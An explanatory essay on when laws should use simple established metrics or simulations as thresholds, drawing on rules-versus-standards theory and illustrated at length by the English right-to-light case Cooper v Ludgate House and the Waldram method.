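# Simple Established Metrics and Accurate Simulation as Legal Thresholds

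## What a legal threshold is and what a simulation offers instead

Laws often attach consequences to numbers, such as an age, a speed or a weight of pollutant. Under the US Clean Air Act, a chemical plant needs a permit if it emits, or could emit, 100 tons a year of a regulated pollutant. An engineer can work out that figure from the plant's equipment and operating hours. The engineer could also use a computer model of the plume to calculate how much of the pollutant people downwind would breathe, based on the height of the chimney, the local winds and the shape of the ground. The permit requirement depends on the tonnage, but the amount people breathe is closer to the law's purpose, because people are harmed by breathing the pollutant.

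The plume model is a simulation, which is a model that computes how a system would behave under stated assumptions. Legislators and judges have had to choose between a simple measure and a simulation for daylight in buildings, bank capital, car emissions and aircraft noise. They have often kept the simple measure even when the simulation could describe the facts more closely.

### Metric, cut-off and consequence

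*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), a study that California's governor requested, describes a threshold as a simple decision rule under which anyone who exceeds a set value of some quantity comes under more scrutiny. "Legal threshold" here means a metric, a cut-off and a consequence together. The metric is a defined quantity and the procedure for measuring it, such as tons of pollutant per year, estimated in a prescribed way. The cut-off is the value of the metric at which the legal position changes, which in this example is 100 tons for chemical plants and certain other kinds of facility, and 250 for the rest. The consequence is the need for a permit.

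Separating the parts of a threshold helps because people who complain about it may want different changes. Someone who finds 100 tons too strict wants a different cut-off, while someone who thinks tons are the wrong thing to count wants a different metric. A third critic might accept both and object only to the consequence, because a full permit is too much to require on the basis of so rough a number.

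A simulation can replace only the metric in a legal threshold. The plume model estimates the concentration of pollutant at somebody's front door, but a legislator still has to decide which concentration is too high and what happens when it is exceeded. Setting the cut-off so that a given reading corresponds to the harm the law addresses is called calibration. Bommasani and colleagues observe that most risks vary continuously while thresholds draw sharp boundaries. Better modelling doesn't change this, since a plant just under a simulated limit is barely safer than one just over it.

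The simulation does have an advantage in that it estimates something closer to the harm. Tons per year are a proxy, which officials measure because it tends to vary with the thing they care about. A tall chimney on a windy plain and a short one in a crowded valley can emit the same tonnage and do very different damage. The simulation can account for those differences, and it can also estimate what the air would be like if the plant doubled its output. But it needs assumptions about the weather, the terrain and how long people spend outdoors, which somebody has to choose.

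### Four jobs for a threshold

How much accuracy matters depends on what the threshold is for. Some thresholds decide who is covered by a law. Bommasani and colleagues give two examples. The US Fair Labor Standards Act's test for covering a whole enterprise excludes businesses with less than $500,000 in annual gross revenue, and the European Union's Digital Services Act puts online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU under closer scrutiny.

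Other thresholds trigger a duty to report, keep records, run tests or apply for permission, and crossing one does not imply wrongdoing. Examples include the Clean Air Act figure and a US workplace-safety standard that partly exempts businesses with ten or fewer employees from keeping injury logs.

Errors can do more harm under a pass-or-fail threshold. US law limits lead to 100 parts per million in any accessible part of a product for children of 12 and under, and a toy that exceeds the limit fails. A wrong lead reading can lead to a child being poisoned or a good consignment of toys being destroyed, whereas a wrong headcount under the workplace standard means a few hours of paperwork for somebody or a few missing logs for an inspector.

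Finally, a number can serve as evidence in a dispute. In English cases about new buildings that block a neighbour's light, experts have long presented results from the Waldram method, which calculates how much of a room still gets adequate light from the sky. A judge can weigh such a figure alongside the other evidence. The law can also give a number more force without making it final, through a rebuttable presumption, which is a conclusion the court draws from the metric unless the affected party disproves it. This is one way to keep the simple metric and still give simulation a role, because the party disadvantaged by the metric can present a simulation as proof.

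### Simple, established, fixed, legible

Defenders of an old measure often fail to distinguish four virtues. A measure is simple when it needs few inputs and few steps. It is established when courts, officials and practitioners have used it long enough to know its quirks. It is fixed when the law specifies both the procedure and the inputs, leaving the assessor no choices. It is legible when the regulated party, the regulator and a court can each compute and check it from the same record.

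A measure can easily have one of these properties without the others. Counting employees is very simple, but if a statute doesn't say how to treat part-time staff or on what date to count, one honest inspector can find nine employees and another twelve in the same firm. Conversely, a legislature could name one version of a plume model, one file of weather data and one set of settings. The calculation might take millions of steps, but everyone who ran it would get the same concentration, so the simulation would be a metric under the definition above. Whether it was also legible would depend on access. If the company that wrote the program kept the code secret, or if only the plant's owner held the emissions data, a court could not check the number.

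Access matters even for simple quantities. Bommasani and colleagues conclude from an earlier AI law in New York that when the regulated company alone determines whether a law applies to it, the law may fail because so many companies do nothing. They also point out that quantities become measurable at different times. The developer of an AI model can estimate its training compute (the total number of arithmetic operations used to train it) before training begins, but can't count a product's users until people start using it. A legislator who wants a duty to apply early therefore needs a metric that can be measured by then.

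The length of a rule reveals little about how much it leaves the assessor to decide. In *The Optimal Precision of Administrative Rules* (1983), the law professor Colin Diver imagined an official who wants airline pilots to retire when the expected cost of the accidents they might cause exceeds the cost of replacing them. The official could bar all pilots from flying after they turn 60, bar any pilot who poses "an unreasonable risk of an accident", or publish tables that disqualify pilots with certain combinations of age, experience, blood pressure, eyesight and many other readings. The age rule is simple and fixed. The unreasonable-risk rule is even easier to remember but leaves the assessor almost everything to decide, while the tables are complicated but leave almost nothing to decide.

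Diver wanted three qualities in a rule. Its audience should agree on what its words mean, people should be able to apply it without excessive effort, and it should produce the results its author wanted. He sketched an experiment to measure these qualities. A sample of the audience would decide some hypothetical cases, and the experimenter would record how often they agreed with each other, how long they took, and how often they reached the rulemaker's preferred answer. He thought such scores would be only expensive proxies for the qualities themselves, but the sketch is still useful because it separates agreement among assessors from correctness. For example, assessors would agree almost perfectly on how to apply Diver's absurd ban on pilots whose surnames end in a vowel, even though the ban would be indefensible.

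### Rules and standards

Lawyers have long described part of this problem as a choice between rules and standards. Ehrlich and Posner (1974), in *An Economic Analysis of Legal Rulemaking*, gave an early economic account of that choice, and Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, built on their work. Kaplow distinguishes the two only by when they get their content. A rule gets it before people act, while a standard gets it afterwards, when somebody judges the case. An environmental agency makes a rule if it publishes a list of substances that no one may release into the water supply. It makes a standard if it forbids the release of "hazardous substances" and leaves a court to decide later which ones are hazardous.

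The wording of a law doesn't settle whether it works as a rule. *General Characteristics of Rules* (Kaplow, 1997) argues that if everyone knows judges will rely on a particular government study of toxic substances, a vague ban on hazardous releases works almost like a rule that incorporates the study. An established method can therefore function like a rule even if no statute mentions it.

Kaplow also argues that timing is separate from detail. Rules can be more detailed than standards, although people tend to assume they are cruder. Tax codes, for example, are rules, and they are far more detailed than anything a jury would produce if asked to name a fair tax. Combining timing with detail gives four arrangements, and simulations appear in two of them.

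| | Content settled in advance | Content settled when a case is judged |
|---|---|---|
| **Few inputs** | No airline flying after a sixtieth birthday | An official looks over a pilot's record and decides whether the risk is unreasonable |
| **Many inputs** | Published tables of medical readings, or one named simulation with dictated inputs | Each side's expert builds a simulation and a judge chooses between them |

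Arguments against letting experts dispute rival models in court may only support choosing one model beforehand, and are not by themselves arguments against simulation.

Kaplow argues that the better timing depends largely on how often people will apply the law. A rule usually costs more to create, because someone must investigate the question and commit to an answer. A standard usually costs more to use, because everyone who plans around it and every judge who applies it must work out the answer again. Suppose, hypothetically, that a rule costs $200,000 to prepare and a standard $20,000, and that each use costs $100 under the rule and $1,000 under the standard. The rule costs $180,000 more at the outset and saves $900 per use, so it breaks even at the 200th use. "Use" includes every time someone consults the law before acting, which may happen far more often than court cases. For events that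 are rare and unlike one another, a rule may never save enough to cover the initial investigation, in which case a standard is better.

The analysis covers changes in behaviour as well as cost. People are more likely to act as the law intends when they can find out cheaply what it requires of them. Detailed rules help only those who learn them. In Kaplow's example, most drivers will ignore a complicated scheme of permitted routes for hazardous cargo, which does no harm, while the few firms that carry such cargo every week will study it closely. Kaplow also warns that litigants left free to refine their evidence may spend more than the refinement is worth to society, because each is paying for a better chance of winning. Competing simulations from opposing parties could easily lead to this kind of waste.

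This reasoning applies mainly to laws that penalise past conduct and so shape what people do beforehand. When an official grants a licence or a court issues an injunction, the decision controls future activity directly. Kaplow accepts that precision in the individual case is then worth more, while it may matter less whether people knew the details of the law in advance. Permits and safety approvals also control future activity, so the case for using a simulation is stronger there than in a prosecution.

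### Over-inclusion and under-inclusion

Any simple metric will sort some cases wrongly. The legal theorist Frederick Schauer gave the standard account of these errors in *Playing by the Rules* (1991). A minimum driving age of sixteen rests on a generalisation about age and responsibility. It is over-inclusive because it keeps careful fifteen-year-olds off the road, and under-inclusive because it lets reckless adults drive. The philosopher Judith Wagner DeCew explains in a review of the book that, for Schauer, such mismatches raise the question of whether to keep or revise a rule when counterexamples appear, but do not make the rule defective.

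In *Rules and the Rule of Law*, Schauer (1991) argues that whether a generalisation is a rule depends on what officials do when they notice that it gives the wrong answer. If they set it aside whenever this happens, it was only a rule of thumb. If they still treat it as a reason for decision, it is entrenched, and they are following a rule. An official can also take a middle position, looking for the best result in each case but counting the value of having a rule among the things to weigh. A court that drops a simple metric whenever a simulation contradicts it is in effect using the simulation, and nobody who relied on the metric can be sure of the result.

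Entrenchment also shifts power from whoever applies a rule to whoever wrote it. A police officer told to "ensure safe driving" decides what counts as safe, while one told to ticket everyone above 55 miles an hour decides only how fast a car was going. A fixed metric likewise lets whoever wrote the procedure make decisions that the assessor would otherwise make.

The two errors are seldom equally harmful, and a sensible cut-off reflects that. Diver's birthday rule is a real one, which the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) adopted in 1959. According to the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), which advises federal agencies on their procedures, the FAA conceded that the rule would ground many fit pilots. It kept the rule because flying ability generally declines with age, because no test at the time could measure each pilot's ability well enough, and apparently because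 it judged wasted careers and retraining to be a smaller loss than crashes. The first and third reasons are durable, but the second holds only until somebody invents a good test, so a regulator who relies on it ought to keep checking for one.

### The question

The legal scholar Howard Latin points out that a judge, unlike a scientist, can't put off a decision until the evidence is conclusive, since declining to decide benefits whichever party gains from the status quo. He concludes that legal decision-makers must often rely on crude but workable rules that exclude some relevant considerations.

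Accuracy is how often a method gives the right answer to the legal question. Consistency is the degree to which different assessors reach the same result on the same facts, and predictability is how well a party can know the legal result before it acts. Consistency doesn't guarantee predictability, because a regulator could apply the same secret formula to every plant and leave each owner to guess the result. It is unfair to compare a simple metric, with all the errors of daily use, against a simulation run by disinterested experts with unlimited time. Kaplow similarly criticizes people who assume that courts consider every relevant factor when they apply a standard. In an ordinary negligence case with modest stakes, nobody commissions extensive expert studies.

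The question is when lawmakers and courts should accept a less accurate answer because it is the same for everyone and known in advance.

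## Measuring light in English property law

English judges have faced that choice over daylight for about a century. A tall new building blocks part of its neighbours' view of the sky and darkens their rooms. English law gives the neighbours no general right to compensation, but an owner whose windows have received light across the developer's land for 20 uninterrupted years will usually have acquired a right to light. Chynoweth (2004), in *Progressing the rights to light debate Part I*, the first of three papers on how surveyors handle these disputes, explains that an owner whose right is infringed can claim damages and, in exceptional cases, an injunction to stop the building.

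In *Colls v Home and Colonial Stores* (1904), the House of Lords held that nobody can own light, however long they have enjoyed it. Blocking light infringes a neighbour's right to it only if doing so is a nuisance, meaning a substantial interference with the use of the neighbour's building. The court therefore looks at how much light remains, not how much has been lost. Lord Lindley's test was whether the owner still has "sufficient light according to the ordinary notions of mankind" for the comfortable use of a home, shop or warehouse. An owner can lose most of the light in a very bright room and have no claim, but may have a claim over a small loss if the room was already barely adequately lit.

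In *Cooper v Ludgate House Ltd* (2025), the High Court became the first court to hear detailed argument about rival ways of measuring light. Mr Justice Fancourt traced the *Colls* test to the public interest in development, which sometimes has to override individual rights so long as it does not substantially harm the use of private property. Lindley had admitted that his words were uncertain. In Kaplow's terms they are a standard, but developers would much rather have a number, because they have to settle a building's height years before any judge rules on it.

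### The Waldram method

Percy Waldram, a chartered surveyor and lighting engineer, supplied the measure in the 1920s. Daylight varies widely from hour to hour and the eye adapts to it, so he measured the light in a room as a ratio instead of an amount. The sky factor at a point indoors is the light that reaches it directly from the visible sky, divided by the light that an unobstructed dome of sky would give at the same moment. The calculation treats the sky as equally bright all over. As Chynoweth explains, the sky factor is 100% on an open roof, at most 50% on an upstairs windowsill facing open country, and zero where no sky is visible from the back of a room.

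Waldram set the minimum at 0.2%. British engineers between the wars assumed a standard sky that gave 500 foot-candles, or roughly 5,000 lux (the modern unit for light falling on a surface), so the minimum corresponds to one foot-candle, or about 10 lux. He considered this the least light an adult needs for clerical work, and claimed that average reasonable people would consistently grumble at it.

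A surveyor using the method calculates the sky factor at many points on a plan of the room, all 85 cm above the floor, roughly the height of a desk. The "grumble line" joins the points where the sky factor is exactly 0.2%, and everything on the window side of the line counts as adequately lit. The metric is the percentage of the room on that side, and the room as a whole is well lit if this percentage meets the cut-off of 50%. Courts at first treated a fall to the minimum in any part of a room as an infringement. Waldram proposed the more lenient half-room test in 1928, and surveyors now call it the fifty-fifty rule.

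The calculation ignores window frames, furniture and the colour of the walls. Waldram knew that glass and frames block some light and that walls and neighbouring buildings reflect some into the room, but he thought the loss and gain would roughly cancel out.

An imaginary office is 4 metres wide and 6 metres deep, with a window 2 metres wide in the middle of one end wall. The window's top is 1.5 metres above desk height. A long terrace stands 15 metres away across the street, and its roof is 6 metres above the office's desk height. From a desk 4 metres back from the window, the top of the window is about 21 degrees above the horizontal and the terrace roof about 17.5 degrees. A worker there sees a strip of sky about 3 degrees high, which gives a sky factor of about 0.25%. The grumble line runs just behind the desk, and about 16 of the room's 24 square metres, or 67%, are adequately lit.

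A developer replaces the terrace with a building whose roof is 12 metres above desk height. From the same desk, the new roof is 32 degrees above the horizontal, well above the top of the window, so no sky is visible. The grumble line moves to about 2 metres from the window. Only 8 square metres, or 33% of the room, are still adequately lit, so the room fails. The surveyor can also work backwards to find the roof height that would leave exactly half of the room adequately lit, which is a little over 8 metres above desk height. The developer could therefore have raised the old roofline by about 2 metres, but not 6, without infringing the right.

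Surveyors use the same two lines to value the loss. Chynoweth describes a scale that weights each square metre lost by how dark the room already is. Losses that take a room from 75% lit to 50% count at half their area, and losses from 50% to 25% count in full. The invented office loses 4 square metres in each band, so its weighted loss is 6 square metres, or about 65 square feet. Chynoweth supposes that daylight accounts for about £5 a square foot of the yearly rent of a "high tech" London office, and that buyers expect a 6% return. On those figures, the loss is worth roughly £320 a year, or £5,400 as a lump sum.

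### Where 0.2% came from

Surveyors generally believe that Waldram found the 0.2% figure by asking ordinary people about the light in their rooms. Chynoweth, in *Progressing the rights to light debate* Part 2 (2005), searched the archives for this research and found no published record of it. In a 1923 paper, Waldram and his son mentioned some buildings they had measured in 1912. A government report of 1928, to which Waldram contributed, instead cited work from 1907. The publications about the 1907 work survive and record sky factors in places such as the British Museum and the Royal Courts of Justice, but not what the occupants thought of the light.

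An article from 1909 suggests another origin. Waldram was already recommending a minimum of one foot-candle, but he equated it with a sky factor of 0.1% because he assumed a sky twice as bright as the later standard one. When engineers adopted the dimmer sky, his minimum became 0.2%. Waldram himself held that people judge indoor light relative to the light outside, so if the minimum had come from their reactions, a new estimate of the sky's brightness should not have changed the percentage. Chynoweth infers that Waldram started from one foot-candle and calculated the percentage from it. He accepts that Waldram probably learned a good deal about people's reactions in his daily work, so the figure may be a rule of thumb based on experience, but it does not seem to be the result of an experiment.

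Waldram also relied on other people's reports, but these gave him less support than he claimed. A 1914 study of schools recommended 0.5%. A 1915 survey of factories found an average of 0.25% in those with windows only in the side walls, but 1.8% or more in those also lit from the roof. The one report that endorsed 0.2% came out in 1931, after tests in government offices in Whitehall. The researchers asked people to mark on a plan where the adequate light ended, and the most common answers fell between 0.16% and 0.19%. However, they collected thirteen opinions from a panel of seven experts for every one from somebody who worked in the room, and two of the experts were Waldram and his son.

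Later researchers got higher figures. A study published in 1937 fitted typists' desk lamps with a hidden device that recorded the daylight when a typist switched the lamp on. The average was about 50 lux, equivalent to a sky factor of 1%. Post-war government guidance recommended 1% for living rooms and 2% for kitchens. The typists' figure isn't strictly comparable with Waldram's 0.2%, because it describes the light at one desk, while his marks the edge of the better-lit half of a room, which will be much brighter near the window. But the typists didn't know that anyone was measuring them, so their figure is the most convincing evidence here, and it points to a stricter minimum.

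### How judges have used the method

The courts accepted Waldram's approach in 1922, in *Charles Semon & Co v Bradford Corporation*. Chynoweth's *Progressing the rights to light debate* Part 3 reviewed the sixteen reported cases from then until 2006 in which experts used the method and the judge discussed their evidence. Three of the cases were Irish and the rest English. The court's decision on liability matched the method's result in fourteen of them.

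Judges nevertheless insisted that the fifty-fifty rule was not a rule of law. One called it "a convenient rule of thumb", and another "a useful guide to be adopted or discarded according to the circumstances". Many preferred to hear from the people who used the rooms. After Waldram explained his charts in person to an Irish judge, the judge wrote that they "leave me cold". In two of the other Irish cases, the outcome matched the method although the judge declined to rely on it, so the figure of fourteen somewhat overstates the method's influence.

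Some of their objections were about physics. One judge pointed out that a small obstruction just outside a window and a large one far away can hide the same amount of sky, yet the distant one leaves more reflected light. Another observed that the sky is never equally bright all over, so it matters whether a new building stands to the south or north. Other judges objected to counting only the total area. A workbench beside a window may need good light, and a room can lose that light and still be more than half lit.

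The method's agreement with the courts in fourteen of sixteen cases is not a measure of its accuracy. In twelve of the cases in Chynoweth's table, the method showed too little light in every room at issue, and the court found for the owner. In the other four, at least one room passed. The courts agreed with the method in two of these and found for the owner in the other two, one of which concerned a room that was 51.27% adequately lit. Four cases are very few, but in both disagreements the method was too lenient to the developer. Chynoweth suspects that surveyors advise owners whose rooms pass not to sue. If so, owners whose rooms wrongly pass seldom appear in the law reports, and courts get little chance to notice the error.

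### What a simulation adds

Radiance is a lighting program that architects and planners use to predict how much light will reach each point in a room. Surveyors run it according to a 2018 British Standard for daylight in buildings, which adapts a European one. Radiance calculates several things that Waldram left out.

A simulation program can first replace the uniform dome with a standard overcast sky, which is much brighter overhead than at the horizon. Windows in side walls mostly face the dimmer part, so this change tends to lower the estimate. The program then adds light that reflects off other buildings, the ground and the room's own surfaces, and subtracts the light that the glass and frames block. In the invented office, Waldram's method gives a sky factor of zero at the desk 4 metres back once the tall building is up. A simulation would give a figure above zero, and a higher one if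 the tall building were white. Finally, the program can replace the overcast sky with a weather file for the location, which covers every daylight hour of the year and includes direct sun, so a south-facing room gets a higher figure than an identical one facing north.

Surveyors summarise the output in two ways. The median daylight factor (MDF) uses the overcast sky and, like the sky factor, is a percentage of the light outdoors. The surveyor lays a grid of points across the room, and the MDF is the percentage that half of them reach. The British targets are 0.7% for a bedroom, 1.1% for a living room and 1.4% for a kitchen. The median daylight illuminance (MDI) uses the weather file and is an amount of light in lux. The program finds the level that the light at each point exceeds for half of the year's daylight hours, and the MDI is the level that half of the points reach. The targets for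 the same three rooms are 100, 150 and 200 lux. They are much higher than Waldram's 10 lux partly because they describe ordinary conditions and include reflected light, while his figure covers only direct light from a dull sky.

The assessor has to make many choices before running the program. The *Cooper* judgment lists the reflectance of each surface, the loss of light through the glazing, the parts of the room that count as usable and, where one room serves several purposes, the target that applies. The experts in that case agreed on most of the reflectances, but for a terrace and its wall one used the default value of 0.2 for both and the other used 0.3 and 0.4. Standard practice also excludes a 30 cm border around the room from the grid. In a bedroom 3 metres square this removes 36% of the floor, so the room can meet the target when only 32% of it has enough light.

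The targets are also open to question. The European standard recommends 300 lux across half of the space and at least 100 lux across 95% of it, while the British version recommends only 100 lux across half of a bedroom. Both are design standards for new buildings. The High Court noted that nobody had calibrated them to show whether an existing room has enough light left for ordinary use. Lawyers had tried to use them for that purpose in only one earlier case, in 2020.

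### *Cooper v Ludgate House*

The dispute concerned Arbor, a 19-storey office block near Blackfriars station in London, and two flats in a nearby building. Kevin Cooper owned one, and Stephen and Jennifer Powell owned the other. They asked for an injunction requiring the developer to demolish substantial parts of Arbor, or for damages.

The judge, Fancourt, first had to decide which light to count. Arbor was the first tower on a large site, and the local council had used a statutory power to let the developer build the others even if they infringed rights to light. The owners would receive compensation for those towers but could not stop them. Fancourt held that light passing over the rest of the site should be left out of the calculation, because the owners could no longer protect it. The developer wanted that light counted, and the Powells accepted that they would have had no claim if it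 had been. This decision affected the result more than the choice of measurement method did, and no method could have settled it.

It also ruled out the evidence earlier judges had preferred, which was descriptions of what it was like to live in the darker rooms. The flats had plenty of light at the time of the trial, because most of the other towers did not yet exist and an old building in front of the flats had recently come down. The court therefore had to depend on calculations.

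Ian Absolon, the owners' surveyor, relied on the Waldram method alone. Gordon Ingram, the developer's surveyor, called it far less accurate than the newer methods and relied mainly on MDI and MDF. Their results for the three disputed rooms, with Arbor built, were as follows.

| | Waldram (50% needed) | MDF | MDI |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Powells' bedroom** | Absolon 33.7%, Ingram 35.3% | Ingram 0.5% (0.7% needed) | Absolon 86 lux, Ingram 97 lux (100 needed) |
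| **Cooper's bedroom** | Absolon 28.9%, Ingram 35.4% | Ingram 0.5% (0.7% needed) | Absolon 52 lux, Ingram 95 lux (100 needed) |
| **Powells' living room and kitchen** | Absolon 37.8%, Ingram 40.3% | Below target | Below target |

Every room failed every test, including those Ingram had run for the developer. He still concluded that the light was sufficient. He argued that a room at 97 lux is indistinguishable from one at 100. He treated the kitchen end of the Powells' living room as a separate room, which lifted the remainder above its MDI target. He also borrowed a rule from planning guidance, under which people may not notice a loss of less than 20%. But that rule was devised for other measurements, such as the amount of sky visible from outside a window. In any case, his own MDI figures for the bedrooms had fallen by more than 20% on the comparison that both sides considered correct.

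In the end Ingram relied on plans printed by Radiance, which show different levels of light in a room in different colours. He said that a trained eye could tell from these plans that little had changed. The standard colour scale goes up in steps of half a percentage point, so all patches between 0.5% and 1% have the same colour, even though the target for a bedroom, 0.7%, falls within that band. Several neighbouring colours are also hard to tell apart. Ingram had not worked out how much of each room fell into each band.

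Fancourt found that all three rooms would have too little light and that Arbor was a nuisance to both flats. He accepted several criticisms of Waldram, agreeing that the sky is not uniform and that 25 lux is a more realistic measure of modern needs than about 10. But he thought some critics had misunderstood the 0.2% figure, which is a proxy for whether the whole room will be bright enough under changing skies, not a claim that anyone can work comfortably by 10 lux. Peter Defoe, an academic critic of Waldram's research whom the judge quoted, has estimated that the light exceeds Waldram's level on about 80% of days. He believes Waldram deliberately simplified a complicated problem to get consistent results.

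The judge added that the method errs in both directions. Ignoring frames and glass makes a room look brighter than it is, while ignoring reflections usually makes it look darker. These errors may not cancel out in any particular room. As an illustration only, he cited a textbook example in which an area that was 44.7% well lit on Waldram's method could be as much as 99.8% well lit after all the adjustments that Ingram favoured.

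In paragraph 240, the central passage of the judgment, Fancourt said that the Waldram method had stood the test of time and had the confidence of the industry, and that it was implausible to suppose its calibration was "hopelessly awry in all cases". He also trusted it in this case because the Radiance results, properly analysed, all corroborated it. He said the question would have been harder if the two methods had disagreed or if the Waldram results had been marginal. In paragraph 241 he agreed that the Radiance results provide more useful information about how a loss of light affects a room, and that an expert should consider them in a marginal case.

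The method's long use is weak evidence for it compared with its agreement with Radiance in *Cooper*. Surveyors have accepted the method for a century, and Ingram's own firm had used it to decide which of Arbor's neighbours to approach and how much to offer them. But when both sides of a negotiation use the same method, a settlement shows only that they accept it, not whether people in rooms that pass have enough light. Waldram had made a similar argument for the method in 1923, when he wrote that the figure had survived many closely contested cases. The agreement in *Cooper* covers only three rooms, but it is stronger evidence because Radiance calculates the light differently.

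People quote paragraph 242 for its criticism of the simulations. Fancourt questioned the value of relying on Radiance if it comes down to a "subjective and impressionistic assessment" of coloured pictures, because that replaces an agreed standard with one surveyor's opinion. He was objecting to Ingram setting aside the program's numerical results in favour of its pictures. Earlier in the judgment, he had said that the MDI figures ought to carry more weight if modern technology was the reason for abandoning Waldram.

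Accounts of the case differ on this point. *Judgment handed down in Cooper v Ludgate House Limited* (2025), published by Maitland Chambers, whose barristers represented the owners, quotes the praise of Waldram in paragraph 240 and the criticism in paragraph 242. It mentions that the newer methods might help in a marginal case but omits the finding that they corroborated Waldram here, so a reader could easily conclude that the judge had found the simulations unreliable. The law firm SHMA reports that modern methods have value as evidence but cannot yet displace the legal test of sufficient light. This account is fairer to the simulations, but it confuses the legal test with the method of measurement. The test is still the one in *Colls*, and Waldram's method, too, is only evidence of whether a room meets it.

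Fancourt did have to deal with a conflict between the methods in one part of the judgment. In case a higher court disagreed with him about which light to count, he also considered Cooper's bedroom on the developer's assumptions. The room then passed both simulated tests comfortably, with an MDI of 195 lux against a target of 100. On the Waldram method, Ingram got 52%, a narrow pass, and Absolon got 43%, a clear fail. The surveyors' figures differed because Ingram had left a built-in wardrobe and some floor around the door out of the room's area.

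The judge preferred Absolon's measurement but gave the Radiance results some weight. He concluded that the bedroom probably had too little light, but that the effect on the flat as a whole would not be substantial, so there would have been no nuisance. He also relied on the very bright living room and the two unaffected bedrooms, which makes it hard to say how much difference the simulation made. He did not, however, treat a figure below 50% as conclusive.

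The judge refused to order the demolition of any part of Arbor and instead awarded damages of £500,000 to the Powells and £350,000 to Cooper. He imagined a negotiation in 2019 in which the developer, expecting to gain about £30 million from building Arbor in full, would have offered 12.5% of that, or £3.75 million, to all the neighbours whose rights stood in the way. The New Law Journal's *Light dispute sheds clarity on nuisance* mistakenly gives this figure as the award. The judge allotted a third of the £3.75 million to the two flats, using Ingram's estimate, based on the Waldram results, of how much of Arbor would have to be cut to protect each neighbour's light. He then reduced their shares because they seemed high for flats worth around £1 million each. The Powells' flat had lost only £60,000 in market value, and Cooper's only £20,000.

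## Accuracy: how much a better measurement is worth

The experts in *Cooper* disagreed about how much light would reach the flats and how much light people need. Better software can help estimate the light reaching the flats, but it can't show how much is enough, because that depends on what the law counts as ordinary use.

### Two gaps

A measurement can therefore mislead a court in two ways. The reading may differ from the physical facts (the measurement gap), as when a surveyor leaves out the light that a white wall reflects into a room. Or the physical facts may be a poor guide to the legal question (the relevance gap), as when a court knows exactly how many lux reach a desk but not whether anyone could comfortably work there. Any wrong decisions that a court would still make with a perfectly accurate instrument come from the relevance gap.

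Simulation mainly narrows the measurement gap, as Radiance does by counting reflected light. Some simulations also narrow the relevance gap, as the plume model does by estimating what people breathe. The measurement gap may then widen, because an engineer can usually work out a plant's tonnage more reliably than the concentration at a house two miles away. Even with the exact concentration, the engineer could not tell who will fall ill.

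Diver noticed a similar trade-off in the wording of rules. A vague rule can express its author's aim accurately, but officials will misread it in some cases, which he called errors of misapplication. A precise rule prevents these misreadings but may draw the line in the wrong place, which he called errors of misspecification. A simulation with dictated inputs is a very precise rule. If it measures the wrong thing, checking whether the assessors followed the procedure won't reveal the error.

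### Moving a cut-off to a new metric

Suppose the law limits dust in the air to 40 units, as measured by a monitor that catches only 80% of the dust. Air that just meets the limit contains 50 units. If the legislature later adopts a new monitor that catches all the dust but keeps the number 40, it tightens the limit by a fifth, even though nobody decided that the old limit was too lax.

In this example the legislature can convert 40 to 50, because the old monitor was wrong by the same proportion everywhere. Conversion is harder when the error varies. If the old monitor caught between 60% and 100% of the dust, depending on the type of dust, then air that just met the limit contained anything from 40 to 67 units. Wherever the new limit falls in that range, some sites that used to pass will fail, or some that used to fail will pass, or both. Somebody has to go back to the health evidence and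 decide how much dust is too much.

The same would happen if English courts kept Waldram's 0.2% minimum but let surveyors count reflected light. Many dark rooms would pass, although nobody had found that people need less light than before. A critic who proves that a simulation is closer to the physical facts therefore still has to calibrate the legal threshold to it.

### What fewer errors are worth

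Economists largely took the value of accurate legal decisions for granted until the 1990s, according to Kaplow (1998) in *Accuracy in Adjudication*. In *The Value of Accuracy in Adjudication*, Kaplow (1994) asked what society gains from a more accurate decision and whether the gain covers the cost.

In an invented example, a regulator reviews 100 proposed plants, 30 of which would be harmful. A simple proxy misses 6 of the harmful plants and wrongly flags 7 harmless ones. A simulation misses 3 and wrongly flags 4.

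| | Harmful plants missed | Harmless plants flagged | Total cost if every error costs £100,000 | Total cost if a miss costs £1 million instead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Proxy** | 6 | 7 | £1.3 million | £6.7 million |
| **Simulation** | 3 | 4 | £0.7 million | £3.4 million |

If every error costs £100,000, the simulation saves £600,000 over the 100 plants, so it is worth using if it costs at most £6,000 more per plant than the proxy, including experts' fees, data collection and any delay. If a miss costs £1 million and a false alarm still costs £100,000, the same reduction in errors saves £3.3 million, and the simulation is worth up to £33,000 more per plant. These figures also assume that a disinterested person runs the simulation, since parties who choose their own inputs would add errors.

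The £33,000 somewhat overstates the simulation's value, because a regulator facing such expensive misses would tighten the proxy's cut-off. Suppose the proxy then misses only 3 harmful plants but flags 20 harmless ones. The total cost falls from £6.7 million to £5 million, and the simulation's advantage shrinks to £16,000 per plant. Recalibrating a crude metric can thus provide much of the benefit of a better one at very little expense. The regulator could also run the simulation only on plants close to the cut-off. If all the errors it corrects are among 25 such plants, the original saving of £600,000 is £24,000 per plant simulated.

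The costs of the two errors also determine how strong the evidence of harm should be. If a plant has a probability *p* of being harmful, approving it has an expected cost of *p* × £1 million, and refusing it has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × £100,000. These are equal when *p* is 1/11, or about 9%, so the regulator should refuse any plant with a higher probability of harm, even though about ten in eleven plants just above that threshold would be harmless. If the two errors cost the same, the threshold would be 50%. *Information and the Aim of Adjudication* (Kaplow, 2015) makes this argument about licences, mergers and new drugs, where many small mistakes are better than a few disastrous ones.

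He also warns against judging a legal system by its error rate, since a state could eliminate wrongly decided cases by abolishing its courts. In the example, the proxy is right about 87 plants in 100 and the simulation about 93. If the regulator also applied the proxy to 100 obviously harmless bakeries and got them all right, the proxy's score would rise to 93.5%, but it would be no more accurate on doubtful plants.

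### When people can act on the accuracy

Laws that punish past conduct need a different calculation, because their main benefit comes from influencing what people do before any case begins. *Accuracy in the Determination of Liability* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1994) examines why reducing errors about liability is valuable and how errors affect the best size of penalty. One reason to reduce errors is that wrongly finding people liable and wrongly clearing them both weaken the incentive to obey.

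Suppose the 100 plants are already running, and the regulator checks them all and fines each one it flags £100,000. Under the proxy, the owner of a harmful plant has an 80% chance of a fine and the owner of a harmless one has a 10% chance. Cleaning up a harmful plant therefore saves its owner £70,000 in expected fines. Under the simulation, the chances are 90% and about 6%, so cleaning up saves about £84,000. The regulator could create the same incentive with the proxy by raising the fine to about £120,000, which would cost almost nothing to administer, but the owners of wrongly flagged harmless plants would then pay larger fines.

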